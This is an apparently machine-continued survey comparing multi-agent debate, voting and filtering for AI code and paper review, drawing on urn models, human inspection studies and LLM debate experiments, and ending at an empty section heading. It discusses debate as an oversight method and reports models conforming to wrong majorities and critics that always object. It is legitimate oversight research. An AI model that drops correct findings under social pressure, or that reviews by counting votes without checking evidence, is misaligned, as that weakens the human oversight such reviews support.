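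An argument is stable if small doubts about the subclaims cause only small doubts about the conclusion. Formally, if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a modest number. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies find this has ρ = 4. If all q subclaims must be true for the conclusion to hold, ρ equals q. The method saves work over a full check only when ρ is much smaller than q, so it helps little with a proof in which every step is essential. Correct but unstable arguments lose, which in a review would mean rejecting sound work.

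Like the original proposal, these guarantees concern training, so they don't cover how well two models do when someone only prompts one to attack a code change and the other to defend it.

### A model in which talking doesn't help

In the model of round-table debate that Choi and colleagues analysed, discussion doesn't raise an agent's expected chance of being right. An urn with invented numbers shows why:

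1. Each of five agents has an urn with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one. Its belief in the right answer is 3/5, or 60%.
2. Each agent draws a ball at random, gives that answer and puts the ball back.
3. Every agent sees all five answers, including its own, and adds one ball to its urn for each.
4. Each agent answers again from its updated urn.

On average, three of the five answers are right. An agent therefore expects to add three balls for right answers and two for wrong ones, which keeps its belief at 6/10, or 60%. In any one debate its belief may rise to 80%, if all five answers are right, or fall to 30%, if all are wrong, but these changes cancel out when averaged over many debates. A process whose expected next value equals its present value is called a martingale. The standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game.

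To prove this in general, suppose an agent's urn holds S balls, a share p of which are for the right answer, and the agent reads n answers from agents whose average belief is also p. The urn then holds S + n balls, of which an expected pS + pn are for the right answer, so the expected share is still p. The same calculation applies to every later round.

Even if the average belief stays constant, debate can change how often the final vote is right. In the urn example, a majority of the first five answers is right 68.3% of the time. After one round of debate, the majority is right 66.7% of the time, because all the agents have read the same answers and a bad first round misleads them all. That debate takes ten calls, while a majority of nine independent votes, which take nine calls, would be right 73.3% of the time.

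The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition, but agents that differ or read only some of the others may not. If non-identical agents all read one another and their urns are equally full, individual beliefs can drift, but the group's combined belief is still a martingale.

In Choi and colleagues' experiments, accuracy mostly stayed flat from round to round, as the theoretical model predicts. But discussion can evidently also lower accuracy, since the average for one small model's agents on formal logic fell from 49% to 40% over five rounds.

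### What changes when reasons count

Agents in the urn model count answers without evaluating the reasons for them, so a reply with a failing test attached adds one ball, just like a bare "I agree". If right answers instead added two balls, because their reasons hold up when checked, and wrong answers added one, the expected belief in the right answer would rise from 60% to 68% after one round. If wrong answers were more persuasive and added two balls while right answers added one, it would fall from 60% to 51%.

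This is where the two theories meet. Irving and colleagues assume that truth has an advantage in an argument, and Choi and colleagues work out what happens when it has none. Several papers from 2026 add an advantage to the urn model and find that the expected belief then rises:

- *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) gives more weight to confident messages. Belief in the right answer rises on average if confidence is even mildly informative about correctness.
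- *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds each agent's private critique of the discussion. Belief rises if that critique tends to favour the right answer, and the paper proposes training models so that it does.
- *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares Choi and colleagues' theory with a rival one by Hu and colleagues, in which a single response that fits the truth well raises the expected correctness of the next round.

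All three results hold only under a condition that favors the truth, and they don't show that any particular pair of models meets it. Choi and colleagues tried the most extreme version, in which an agent never abandons a right answer once it has given one. On formal logic, this raised accuracy after five rounds from 50% to 68%. They needed the answer key to do this, which a reviewer doesn't have. But a code reviewer can sometimes write a test that shows the bug. A system can then keep that finding whatever the defender says, unless someone shows that the test is wrong.

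Unequal roles also break the symmetry, though this helps less than it may seem. Suppose a judge who is right 60% of the time reads the opinion of a critic who is right 80% of the time. In the urn model, the judge adds one ball and its expected belief in the correct answer rises to 63%, whereas the critic deciding alone would be right 80% of the time. A judge improves on a better-informed critic only by noticing when the critic is wrong, which usually means checking the critic's evidence. Elasky and colleagues found much the same in practice. Their critics helped only judges that were worse at spotting wrong answers and that checked what the critic told them.

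*When Debate Helps* (2026) found larger gains from debate where the agents' first proposals more often included the right answer. Similarly, an exchange over a list of findings may never get to a defect that isn't on the list.

### Refutation as a filter

Such an exchange therefore acts as a filter that keeps some share of the true findings and some share of the false ones. If it keeps 90% of the true findings and 30% of the false ones, the ratio of true to false findings triples.

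In the earlier invented piece of work, each independent reviewer finds on average 30% of the ten defects and reports 10% of the ten false points. The budget is ten calls, and both exchanges below have the 90% and 30% rates.

| Use of ten calls | Recall | False points reported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten reviewers, union | 97% | 65% | 60% |
| Ten reviewers, at least two must agree | 85% | 26% | 76% |
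| Five reviewers, union, then a five-call filter | 75% | 12% | 86% |
| One reviewer, then a nine-call exchange | 27% | 3% | 90% |

Five reviewers produce about 8.3 true findings and 4.1 false ones, so each filter call has two or three findings to examine. The filter removes 2.9 false findings and loses 0.8 true ones. The plain union of ten reviewers reports 2.23 more defects than this filtered set, but also 5.28 more false findings. The union is better only if finding a defect is worth more than 5.28/2.23, or about 2.4, times as much as avoiding a false finding.

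Using nine calls on one reviewer's report gives the highest precision but leaves at least seven of the ten defects unreported on average. It beats five reviewers and a filter only if a false alarm does about five times as much harm as reporting a defect does good. The exchange might uncover new defects, for instance if the critic rereads the code to answer the defender. To match the recall of five reviewers and a filter, it would have to find nearly five of the defects the first reviewer missed.

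The break-even point between the plain union and the filtered one depends on the quality of the filter:

| True findings kept | False findings kept | Recall | Precision | Union is better if a defect is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 83% | 100% | 4.7 false alarms |
| 90% | 10% | 75% | 95% | 2.7 false alarms |
| 90% | 30% | 75% | 86% | 2.4 false alarms |
| 90% | 60% | 75% | 75% | 1.8 false alarms |
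| 70% | 30% | 58% | 83% | 1.4 false alarms |

If finding a defect is worth raising ten false alarms, as it may be with a security hole, all ten calls should go to reviewers, even when a perfect filter is available. A filter that discards 30% of true findings can do more harm than good. It loses 2.5 true findings to remove 2.9 false ones, so if finding a defect is worth more than about 1.15 false alarms, it would be better to stop after five reviewers and save the money.

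The even split is also arbitrary. If a single call could filter the whole list equally well, nine reviewers and one filter call would give 86% recall at 82% precision. Extra filter calls are justified only if they clearly improve the filter.

The strongest alternative to the filter is a simple vote that keeps a finding only if at least two of the ten reviewers report it. The vote needs no extra calls, apart from matching the findings. In this example, it does better than both the plain union and the five-call filter whenever a defect is worth between about 1.4 and 3.2 false alarms.

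Much of that success depends on the assumption that reviewers make errors independently. If all ten reviewers make the same false point, it gets ten votes, and only a check of the evidence can remove it. A filter can provide that check, but not if it runs on the same model as the reviewers and accepts the same false points. Voting is also worse at keeping real defects that few reviewers notice. If each reviewer has a 10% chance of noticing a defect, it reaches the final review 26% of the time under the two-vote rule and 37% of the time with five reviewers and the filter.

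The ways of spending the same ten calls rank differently when the goal is a verdict. Suppose work is rejected if any finding survives, and compare the faulty work with sound work that has the ten false points but no defects. The union of ten reviewers rejects the sound work almost every time. One reviewer followed by the exchange rejects the sound work 26% of the time and the faulty work 97% of the time. Ten independent reviewers do better still if a finding needs four votes, rejecting the sound work 12% of the time and the faulty work 99% of the time. If the faulty work has only one defect, the exchange catches it 27% of the time and the four-vote rule 35%, while the union catches it 97% of the time.

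## What studies of human reviewers found

Software engineers debated a similar choice long before language models existed. In the inspection process Fagan described in 1976, reviewers first read a document alone and then met to search it for defects together. Meetings were expensive and hard to schedule, so from the 1990s researchers compared real groups, which met, with nominal groups, whose members never talked. The researchers produced each nominal group's report by merging its members' lists and removing duplicates.

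### Do meetings find new defects?

McCarthy, Porter and colleagues, in *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives*, describe two AT&T studies that measured how many defects first came up at the inspection meeting. In Votta's 1993 study of 20 design inspections, only about 5% did. In a later study of more than 100 code inspections, the average was 33%, though the share was 80% at some meetings and zero at many.

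Interviews with developers suggested one reason meetings can seem productive. Some developers searched for defects while reading alone, but others read only to get to know the code and saved the search for the meeting. The researchers also had field notes on 40% of the code inspections, and in these, only 30% of the defects first found at meetings came out of a visible discussion. Reviewers may have found many of the rest simply because they were looking a second time.

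To test this, McCarthy and colleagues had 21 graduate students inspect two software specifications in teams of three. Each inspection had two phases of up to two and a half hours. In one arrangement, reviewers searched alone and then met. In another, they searched alone in both phases and never met. In the third, they used the first phase only to prepare for the meeting. The table gives the average share of known defects that the teams found.

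| Arrangement | Water-level monitor (42 defects) | Cruise control (26 defects) |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare alone, then meet | 38% | 15% |
| Search alone, then meet | 29% | 23% |
| Search alone twice, then merge the lists | 47% | 42% |

Across both documents, the teams that never met found 46% of the defects, while the two arrangements with meetings found 23% and 19%. These averages exaggerate the gap, because four of the five inspections without a meeting were of the water-level document, where defects were easier to find. The teams that never met still found a larger share of the defects in each document, but there were only 13 inspections in all, and three of the table's six figures each come from a single inspection. The experiment is valuable because a second solo search and a meeting had the same time limit, which makes it close to a budget-matched comparison.

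*A Family of Empirical Studies* (2010) adds an experiment with 27 professional developers. The teams without meetings again found the most defects, and they also reported the most false positives. Only 5 of 42 defects turned up more often in inspections with meetings, and only one of those differences was statistically significant.

*Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?* (Johnson and Tjahjono, 1998) reports a separate experiment with 24 groups of three. Reviews with meetings took significantly more effort and did not turn up significantly more defects, but they were better at reducing false positives, and participants preferred them. *Assessing software review meetings* (Porter and Johnson, 1997) reanalysed data from the two research programmes in a common framework and found "many striking similarities".

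### What meetings remove

Sabaliauskaite (2004), in *Investigating Defect Detection in Object-Oriented Design and Cost-Effectiveness of Software Inspection*, recorded what each team had before and after its meeting. Fifty-four students in 18 teams of three looked for planted defects in the design diagrams of one of two systems. They had up to an hour alone and half an hour together. Added up over all the teams, the results are:

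| | Merged lists before the meeting | Team reports after it |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of a possible 243 | 166 (68%) | 138 (57%) |
| False findings | 196 | 78 |
| Precision | 46% | 64% |

The meetings found five new defects and lost 33 that at least one member had already found. As a filter, they kept 80% of the real findings and at most 40% of the false ones, which is somewhat worse than the invented filter in the earlier ten-call example. They removed 118 false findings at a net loss of 28 defects, so the merged list is the better report only if finding a defect is worth more than about four false alarms. This comparison leaves out the extra half-hour per person that the meeting takes.

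Some teams didn't finish within the time limit, which may have made the meetings look less effective than they could be. In *Investigating the influence of software inspection process parameters on inspection meeting performance*, a study of 31 teams, those that put more effort into meetings tended to find more new defects in them. But the merged lists still contained significantly more defects than the teams' final reports, whatever the defects' severity.

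The value of filtering out false findings also depends on how common they are. Sabaliauskaite cites one earlier study in which about half of all reported issues were false and another in which only about 1% were. A meeting to remove false findings would have been nearly useless in the second case.

Meetings may filter findings partly by how many reviewers noticed them. *Software group reviews and the impact of procedural roles on defect detection*, a thesis on reviews of COBOL code, found that a defect was likely to survive the meeting if two or more reviewers had noticed it beforehand. The study of 31 teams found the same tendency. A rule that keeps any finding reported by at least two reviewers would do that part of the filtering without a meeting. These experiments compare meetings with the combined findings of individual reviewers, so they don't show how much the discussion itself adds.

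### Different instructions and different people

Half of Sabaliauskaite's teams used a common checklist. In the other half, each member read from the perspective of a different stakeholder in the software, which was meant to spread the reviewers over more defects. In these teams, fewer defects were found by more than one member, an average of 3 instead of 5.6 on one system and 2.2 instead of 6 on the other. But their merged lists also contained fewer of the defects, 62% instead of 71% on the first system and 64% instead of 77% on the second, because each reviewer found less.

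*A Family of Empirical Studies* reports a better result for specialised instructions. Reviewers with step-by-step procedures for one class of defect found more defects of that class than reviewers with a checklist, and as many defects of other classes. The results may differ because of how well the instructions worked, so anyone who gives AI reviewers separate roles should check each reviewer's recall as well as how much their findings overlap.

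The same slides describe 88 inspections of a compiler at the telecommunications company Lucent over 18 months. The researchers randomly varied the number of reviewers and teams. Two reviewers found more defects than one did, but four found no more than two did, and splitting the same number of reviewers into two teams made no difference. The arrangement of reviewers explained about 2% of the variation in defects found per line of code, while the code itself and the identity of the reviewers explained about half.

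### Two readers and one verdict

Breast screening produces a verdict rather than a list of findings. Two radiologists can read the same mammogram separately, and the clinic then must decide whether to call the patient back for more tests. If either reader's request is enough, a single reviewer has a veto. Alternatively, the two readers can settle disagreements by consensus or through arbitration, usually with a third reader.

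For the same pair of readings, arbitration of disagreements can't find more cancers than the either-reader rule, because it can only cancel call-backs. It can still call back fewer patients than a single reader would. In an invented example, each reader would call back 50 of 1,000 patients, and they agree on 30 of them. The either-reader rule calls back 70. If an arbitrator reviews the 40 disputed cases and upholds 10, the total falls to 40. Whether that reduction is worthwhile depends on how many cancers are among the 30 cancelled call-backs. Arbitration adds little work in this example because the third reader sees only 4% of the cases.

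Radiologists use "recall" to mean calling a patient back. A high recall rate in a screening study therefore means that many patients were called back, not necessarily that many cancers were found.

### Two committees, one paper

In 2021, NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent some submissions to two committees that did not communicate. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a language model to split the public reviews of 298 of these papers into separate points, mostly to see how often the committees had noticed the same things.

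Only 34.3% of the reviewers' points also appeared in the other committee's reviews, even counting matches that were looser or more detailed than the original. The overlap was 40.4% for conceptual points, such as a complaint that the techniques look incremental, and 30.9% for concrete points that a reader can settle by checking the paper, such as a missing baseline. The overall overlap was 11.9% when only exact restatements counted.

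A paper usually had seven or eight reviewers across both committees, and together they raised 27 distinct issues on average. Of these issues, 81% were each raised by only one reviewer. One randomly chosen reviewer raised 20% of the paper's issues, three together raised 48%, and six raised 83%.

Liu and colleagues also estimated how many issues would be raised in total if more reviewers of the same kind were added. They used a formula for estimating the number of species in an area from repeated field trips, with issues in place of species and reviewers in place of trips. If m reviewers raise S issues, f₁ of them once and f₂ of them twice, the estimated total is S + ((m − 1)/m) × f₁(f₁ − 1)/(2(f₂ + 1)). For example, if eight reviewers raise 27 issues, 22 of them once and three twice, the estimate is about 78. The median estimate for the real papers was about 90. On average, one reviewer raised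 about 6% of the estimated total and a committee of three or four raised 18%.

These percentages measure coverage of the points reviewers would raise, not recall of real defects, since the points include praise and matters of taste. As with Nielsen and Landauer's method, failing to match reports that make the same point also inflates the estimate.

The committees agreed more on verdicts than on reasons. They disagreed on whether to accept 23% of the papers. Two committees would often agree by chance, because such a conference rejects most submissions. If new committees had reviewed the same submissions, about half of the accepted papers would have been different.

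### How often the criticisms were wrong

For 101 of the papers, Liu and colleagues had a language model, Grok 4.5, check the reviewers' and committee chairs' points against the manuscript. The model could call a point refuted only if it quoted a passage that contradicted the point. It called about 34% of the points with a clear verdict refuted. Many points had no clear verdict, so refuted points made up 18.2% of all the concrete points it judged.

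The 34% probably overstates the error rate. The model read the final version of each paper, and 89% of the refuted points were claims that something was missing, which the authors may have added after the review. The check could also refute any kind of claim but uphold only claims that something was missing, so a reviewer who correctly spotted a faulty proof step got no credit.

Points that both committees raised were right no more often than points that only one raised. This weakens the case for voting rules, which rely on real defects getting more votes than false ones. But using final versions may hide some of the benefit of agreement, because authors had the most reason to fix what both committees had asked for.

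The more reviewers raised an issue, the more likely the chair was to include it in the decision note. Notes included 5.7% of the issues raised by one reviewer, 27.1% of those raised by two and 56.5% of those raised by three or more. Whether the paper actually had the problem made no visible difference. Inspection teams did much better at telling real findings from false ones, plausibly because they went back to the document, while a chair can write a note from the reviews alone. If so, an AI judge that reads only the reports may also just count how many reviewers raised each issue.

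### What carries over to models

The inspection studies are closer to deliberation than to a critic-defender exchange, because the team members cooperated and nobody was assigned to attack or defend a finding. Their most transferable result is that more solo searching finds more defects, while discussion mostly removes findings, false ones more than real ones.

Human and AI reviewers face different practical constraints, however. An inspection at Lucent took about 20 person-hours, not counting setup and repairs, and finding a time when everyone was free delayed the work. Model runs don't have this scheduling problem. People also tire, so a second long search may be worse than the first, whereas a new model run starts fresh. But a person remembers the first search and can look elsewhere the second time. A new run has no record of the first search unless someone gives it the earlier report,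 and then it's no longer independent.

People may also drop a sound objection because a senior colleague disagrees. Models have no rank, but they can drop an objection after a confident reply, as the critic did in Qiu and Gill's example. Having reviewers write separate reports protects against both problems.

The largest difference between human reviewers and copies of one model is in their blind spots. Human reviewers have different training and interests, which helps explain why two committees overlap so little. Copies of one model have the same training, so adding copies may reveal fewer new defects than adding people. When Liu and colleagues used a model to simulate a varied pool of reviewers, they assigned each run a different field of issues to look at.

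They then gave simulated reviewers a shared checklist and compared each committee's average score with the average of the whole pool scoring without it. For committees of three, the checklist cut the mean squared error by 58% on NeurIPS papers and by 21% on papers from ICLR, another machine-learning conference. It made individual scores more alike but also shifted them all in the same direction, and adding reviewers can't average out a shared shift. Committees without the checklist were as accurate as those with it once they reached ten reviewers on the NeurIPS papers and five on the ICLR papers.

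## Debate against voting on questions with one right answer

In round-table debate, models read one another's answers and revise their own. Researchers usually test it on exam questions and math problems that a program can score, and compare it with a majority vote among independent answers.

A budget-matched comparison tests three agents that each answer three times against a vote among nine independent answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) made an early case for this kind of comparison in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*.

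### What discussion adds to a vote

Choi and colleagues separated the effect of voting from the effect of discussion by taking a majority vote among five agents before and after they talked. The agents were copies of either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B, open-weight models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The seven tasks ranged from arithmetic to medical exam questions. The table gives average accuracy.

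| Model | One agent | Five agents, vote before discussion | Five agents, vote after two rounds of discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% |

Voting raised the Qwen agents' average score by almost five points, but the debate that followed lowered it by about three. After five rounds of debate, the average was 70.5%, lower than a single agent's. Debate also had the larger budget, since two rounds took fifteen calls and the first vote took five.

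The results differed between tasks, which the averages don't show. Qwen's first vote beat the two-round debate by 23 points on arithmetic and by 5 on math word problems. Debate tied or won on the other five tasks, but its average lead was 1.3 points, a small gain for three times as many calls. On formal logic, the lead was two questions. Llama's first vote beat debate on five of the seven tasks.

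In the worst arrangement, a central agent read the other agents' answers and wrote a new one. With Qwen, this averaged 65.5% after two rounds, well below a single agent. Having a small model merge other models' reports can evidently make the results worse.

Choi and colleagues also tried to improve the debate by having any agent whose answer matched the previous majority keep that answer instead of reconsidering. This raised Qwen's average after two rounds to about 76%, still slightly worse than voting once and stopping.

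### Nine answers each

In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) compared debate with voting, using the same number of answers for each. They tested 23 open-weight models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. In the debates, three copies of a model answered over three rounds, with their first answers counted as a round. The votes used nine independent answers from the same model. Each task had 100 questions.

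| Task | One agent | Debate | Vote among nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| Math word problems | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic multiple choice | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common-sense multiple choice | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Outside arithmetic, where most models already scored close to 100%, debate beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 points. It didn't beat the nine votes by a statistically significant margin on any task, and it did significantly worse than them on the common-sense questions, by 2.3 points.

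The models wrote about the same amount of text under both methods, but the debaters also had to read each other's answers. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as voting, counting everything the models read and wrote, and took 1.6 times as long.

The discussions did correct mistakes. Agents switched from a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%. In the urn model, these switches would balance. But the team's vote stays the same when an agent switches to an answer that most of its team already holds, so individual agents can improve much more than the team does.

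Most of debate's benefit came from the first exchange. Ferreira and colleagues varied the number of debate rounds for ten teams of three different models. The teams averaged 84.6% when they voted without debate, 87.2% after one exchange, and between 87.0% and 87.5% with up to three more. The first exchange also doubles the number of calls, which a vote could have used for three more independent answers, so the first gain can't all be credited to debate.

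In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with Llama 3 agents on yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. Accuracy fell slightly when three agents talked for more rounds before voting, and rose slightly when more agents joined a three-round discussion. They didn't test a vote without discussion, so their results only compare ways to arrange a debate.

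### How discussion loses right answers

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) studies what happens to right answers during a debate. Ten copies of a model answered a question, and each then revised its answer twice. In the debate, each copy saw the other nine copies' answers and reasoning before revising. In the control, called self-correction, each copy saw only its own previous answer. Both procedures took thirty calls and ended with a vote.

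The word problems came from GSM-Hard, which uses unusually large numbers, and the exam questions covered hard subjects such as college physics and formal logic.

| Model | Word problems, debate | Word problems, self-correction | Exam questions, debate | Exam questions, self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 62.0% | 65.3% |
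| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% |

Self-correction did better in all six comparisons, though its two leads with Llama could be due to chance. Bertalanič and Fortuna report that debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens.

They blame conformity, and say that up to 85.5% of agents adopted the majority's answer. That figure seems to include agents who already held that answer, so it overstates how many switched to it. The comparison with self-correction is better evidence. On the exam questions, an average of 90% of Qwen's agents agreed with one another after debating, compared with 82% after self-correction, yet the debating teams were right less often.

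Ministral's agents were the most likely to abandon a right answer after reading the other agents' responses. On the word problems, they did so 70% of the time, compared with 7% for Qwen's agents. In 100 of 300 trials, Ministral's team was right after self-correction but wrong after debate. In 56 of those 100, most of the team had been right before the debate began.

Another control replaced the other agents' reasoning with reasoning about unrelated problems. Qwen then got 63.2% of the word problems right, over four points more than with real debate. The unrelated text may have contained some useful arithmetic, but the agents probably weren't learning much from each other's arguments if unrelated ones worked better.

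Debate also reduced the number of questions that at least one agent got right. Before revising, at least one of Ministral's ten agents had the right answer to 57% of the word problems. Self-correction raised this to 67%, while debate lowered it to 53%. The other two models also ended lower after debate than after self-correction. If reviewers drop minority findings as readily as these agents dropped minority answers, the union of their findings may contain fewer defects after a discussion than before it.

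A single agent sometimes did better than a debate. When Bertalanič and Fortuna told one Qwen agent to take its time and verify its work, it answered 66.7% of the exam questions correctly using 619 tokens per question, while the debate answered 60.7% correctly using 17,401. On the word problems, however, the single agent got only 43.5% right, compared with the debate's 58.8%.

The results were less one-sided for Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length before answering. On the exam questions, it scored 90% with debate, 87% with self-correction and 86% with a simple vote among its ten initial answers. On the word problems, it scored 72%, 74% and 73% respectively. Each task had only 100 questions, and debate took three times as many calls as the simple vote, so its four-question lead on the exam questions is weak evidence. The results still leave open whether models that reason for longer benefit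 more from discussion.

### Mixing models

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so debate might help more when the models are different. Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three models from different families and compared each team's debate with a vote among nine answers from the same three models. Debate scored 1.04 points lower on average (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 1.61). The gap was almost the same on a second set of questions.

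They also tried pairs of models and larger teams. In twenty comparisons, covering five types of team on four tasks, debate won by a statistically significant margin only once, by 2.8 points on the academic questions, and that could easily be luck. Debate also led by 0.4 points in teams made up entirely of strong models. That lead is too small to justify the extra tokens, but it fits the idea that better models lose less by debating.

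Mixing models did help when they voted without debating. In 19 cases on the knowledge questions, a debating team of weak or middling models beat its best member by at least ten points, and by 13.5 on average. A vote among the same models gained 16.4 points in those cases. So a buyer who has several small models and doesn't know which is best should probably have them vote rather than debate.

Bertalanič and Fortuna found one large exception. A team of five Llama and five Ministral agents got 62% of the word problems right by debating and 50% by self-correcting. On the exam questions, self-correction did better, with 54.5% right compared with 48% for debate. The researchers ran this experiment only once, with about 100 questions per task, so it mainly shows how much the result can depend on the team and the task.

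Personas were a poor substitute for different models. Ferreira and colleagues gave copies of the same model identities such as a dread pirate captain or a Zen master who speaks in koans. On the non-arithmetic tasks, debates with three nearly identical personas scored 4.2 to 7.3 points lower than ordinary debate. Three very different personas reduced scores less, but still didn't beat having none. A role like "security reviewer" is relevant to the job, so it may not hurt performance in the same way.

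### Limits that handicap one side

Differences of a point or two can also come from the test setup. A debate's transcript grows every round, and five of the models in Ferreira and colleagues' study filled their context windows (the amount of text a model can handle at once). They then returned empty answers, which counted as wrong, so debate seemed to trail voting by 1.8 points. With larger windows, the gap shrank to 0.06 points.

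The opposite happened on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where debate first seemed to lead by 3.2 points. Eight models had a limit of 4,096 tokens for reasoning, and when answering independently they often hit it before reaching a conclusion. Debaters could finish sooner in later rounds by building on other agents' answers. When Ferreira and colleagues raised the limit tenfold, debate trailed by 0.6 points, a difference well within chance.

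Bertalanič and Fortuna had a similar problem with Ministral on the exam questions. With a limit of 350 tokens per answer, 82% of its final debate answers broke off before giving a result, and debate trailed self-correction by 26 points. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, debate trailed by only three points. Anyone comparing review arrangements should therefore count the empty and unfinished reports in each before comparing their accuracy.

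### A case where debate won

The main result favoring debate comes from *MADIAVE* (Huang and Caragea, 2025). For each of 1,610 products, models used the photo and title to work out an unstated property, such as the neckline of a dress, and chose the answer from a list. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o that debated for five rounds were right 87.9% of the time, compared with 86.7% for a vote among ten independent GPT-4o answers and 85.7% for a single answer. Debate and voting each took ten calls, though the debaters also had to read each other's responses.

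The lead over voting is about 20 products, and part of it seems to come from choosing the best rounds afterwards, an advantage the vote didn't have. Huang and Caragea give the accuracy after each round for five product categories, and the 87.9% combines the best round in each category, which was the second for footwear but the fifth for clothing.

With the debate fixed at five rounds, they report 86.8% accuracy overall, although their category figures average 87.2%. Either way, debate's lead shrinks to between two and eight products. Debate was ahead on clothing and home goods, level on food, and behind on footwear and jewellery.

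Debate did better with fewer rounds. After two rounds, which take four calls, the pair scored 87.4%, about 12 products more than the ten votes. This is the experiment's best case for debate, because the pair beat voting with fewer calls. But two rounds was also the best of the four lengths tested, and a gap of 12 could easily be chance if exactly one of the two methods was right on more than about 40 products.

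Five agents debating for two rounds also take ten calls, but they scored 86.2%, less than the vote. So even on this task, whether debate or voting wins at ten calls depends on how the debate divides the calls between agents and rounds.

Mixing different models can't explain the win, because both debaters were GPT-4o. When Huang and Caragea paired a stronger model with a weaker one, the weaker model corrected about 500 answers in the first exchange, but the stronger model got worse as it adopted bad reasoning from the weaker one.

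The images may matter more. Huang and Caragea suggest that debaters can combine clues from the photo and the text, such as by checking a package's stated size against its picture. Voting also helped unusually little here, since ten answers scored only one point higher than a single answer. That suggests GPT-4o kept making the same mistakes, which more votes can't fix but a partner who points out an overlooked detail might. Huang and Caragea didn't run the same comparison without images, so the images' role remains a guess.

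### Predicting which questions need debate

If debate helps on some questions and hurts on others, a system could vote first and debate only where debate is likely to help. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi tested this in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), using Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B. They compared a single answer, a vote among three answers, and a debate in which two agents each spoke three times before a moderator decided.

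Each method could write up to 960 tokens per question. On 300 questions that require combining facts from several passages, Llama typically wrote 26 tokens in total for its three votes and 518 for its debate. Counting the tokens read as well as those written, the debate used 2.4 times as many as the votes.

On those questions, debate scored higher than voting with Llama (43.7% to 40.3%) but lower with Ministral (47.0% to 49.0%). On 150 math word problems, debate scored 23 points lower than voting with Llama and about five points higher with Ministral. But a single Ministral answer without random sampling beat both of its other results by more than ten points, probably because random sampling caused arithmetic errors in the votes.

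If someone could always pick a method that answered correctly whenever any of the three did, accuracy on the multi-passage questions would be about 14 points higher than with the best single method. Much of that gain may be impossible to achieve, because random sampling alone makes some attempts succeed and others fail, and no system can predict which will succeed.

Hu and colleagues tried to use how much the three votes differed to predict when debate would help. The table shows the number of questions where debate changed a wrong vote to a right one and the number where it changed a right vote to a wrong one.

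| The three votes | Llama, fixed | Llama, spoiled | Ministral, fixed | Ministral, spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 17 | 18 | 5 | 8 |
| Two against one | 14 | 17 | 8 | 16 |
| All different | 16 | 2 | 14 | 9 |

Debate helped more than it hurt only when all three votes differed. A system that debates only in those cases would score 45.0% with Llama and 50.7% with Ministral, which is 1.3 and 1.7 points better than using the best single method every time. Both gains are small enough to be due to chance.

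When all three votes differ, there is no majority, so the vote is usually wrong and debate has few right answers to overturn. This is a simpler explanation for why debate does less harm there than Hu and colleagues' conclusion that disagreement shows where debate is safe. Ministral's votes were right on only about 18 of the 93 questions where they all differed, and debate overturned half of those right answers. When its votes all agreed, they were right about 72 times, and debate overturned only eight of those answers. A three-way split is therefore a good reason to use more compute on a question, but a few more votes might work as well as a debate, though the experiment didn't test this.

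The rule also misses most of the questions where debate helps. With Llama, 31 of the 47 wrong votes that debate fixed had at least two agents in agreement. In code or proof review, these correspond to errors that several reviewers share, which disagreement can't reveal.

Hu and colleagues also tried to find such errors using little compute, by asking Llama to give one reason its answer might be wrong and then keep or change it. They tested this on the 127 questions where all three votes agreed. Llama changed its answer every time, including the 66 times it had been right. The prompt may have pushed it towards changing, and they didn't test a more neutral version. But if a critic always objects, its objections can't help a judge decide whether the work is wrong.

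### From choosing answers to finding defects

Every agent in these experiments had to choose an answer. The good results for voting therefore support voting on verdicts much more than voting on individual findings, where a reviewer who overlooks a defect effectively votes against it.

Debate might also work differently in a search for defects. In a multiple-choice question, the right answer is already listed, and the agents only have to pick it. When reviewers look for defects, one who reads about a bug may then find a related one that nobody had reported. None of these experiments could detect that benefit.

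Most of the agents were also small models. GPT-4o is from 2024, and even the newer reasoning models, such as Qwen3.5-27B, are well behind today's best. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models partly because a model that already gets nearly everything right leaves little for debate to improve. That problem is less serious in review, where even a model as strong as Claude Opus 4.6 missed many faulty steps.

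## How much more repeated independent review finds

A reviewer that misses a bug on one reading may notice it on the next. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* measures how often this happens and how many false alarms the extra readings add. Zhaohe Dong, an independent researcher, directed the work, and an AI agent running on Claude designed, ran and wrote up the experiments. The experiments had no human raters, but this matters little for the main figures because hidden tests were used to determine which programs were faulty.

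### Eight readings of the same program

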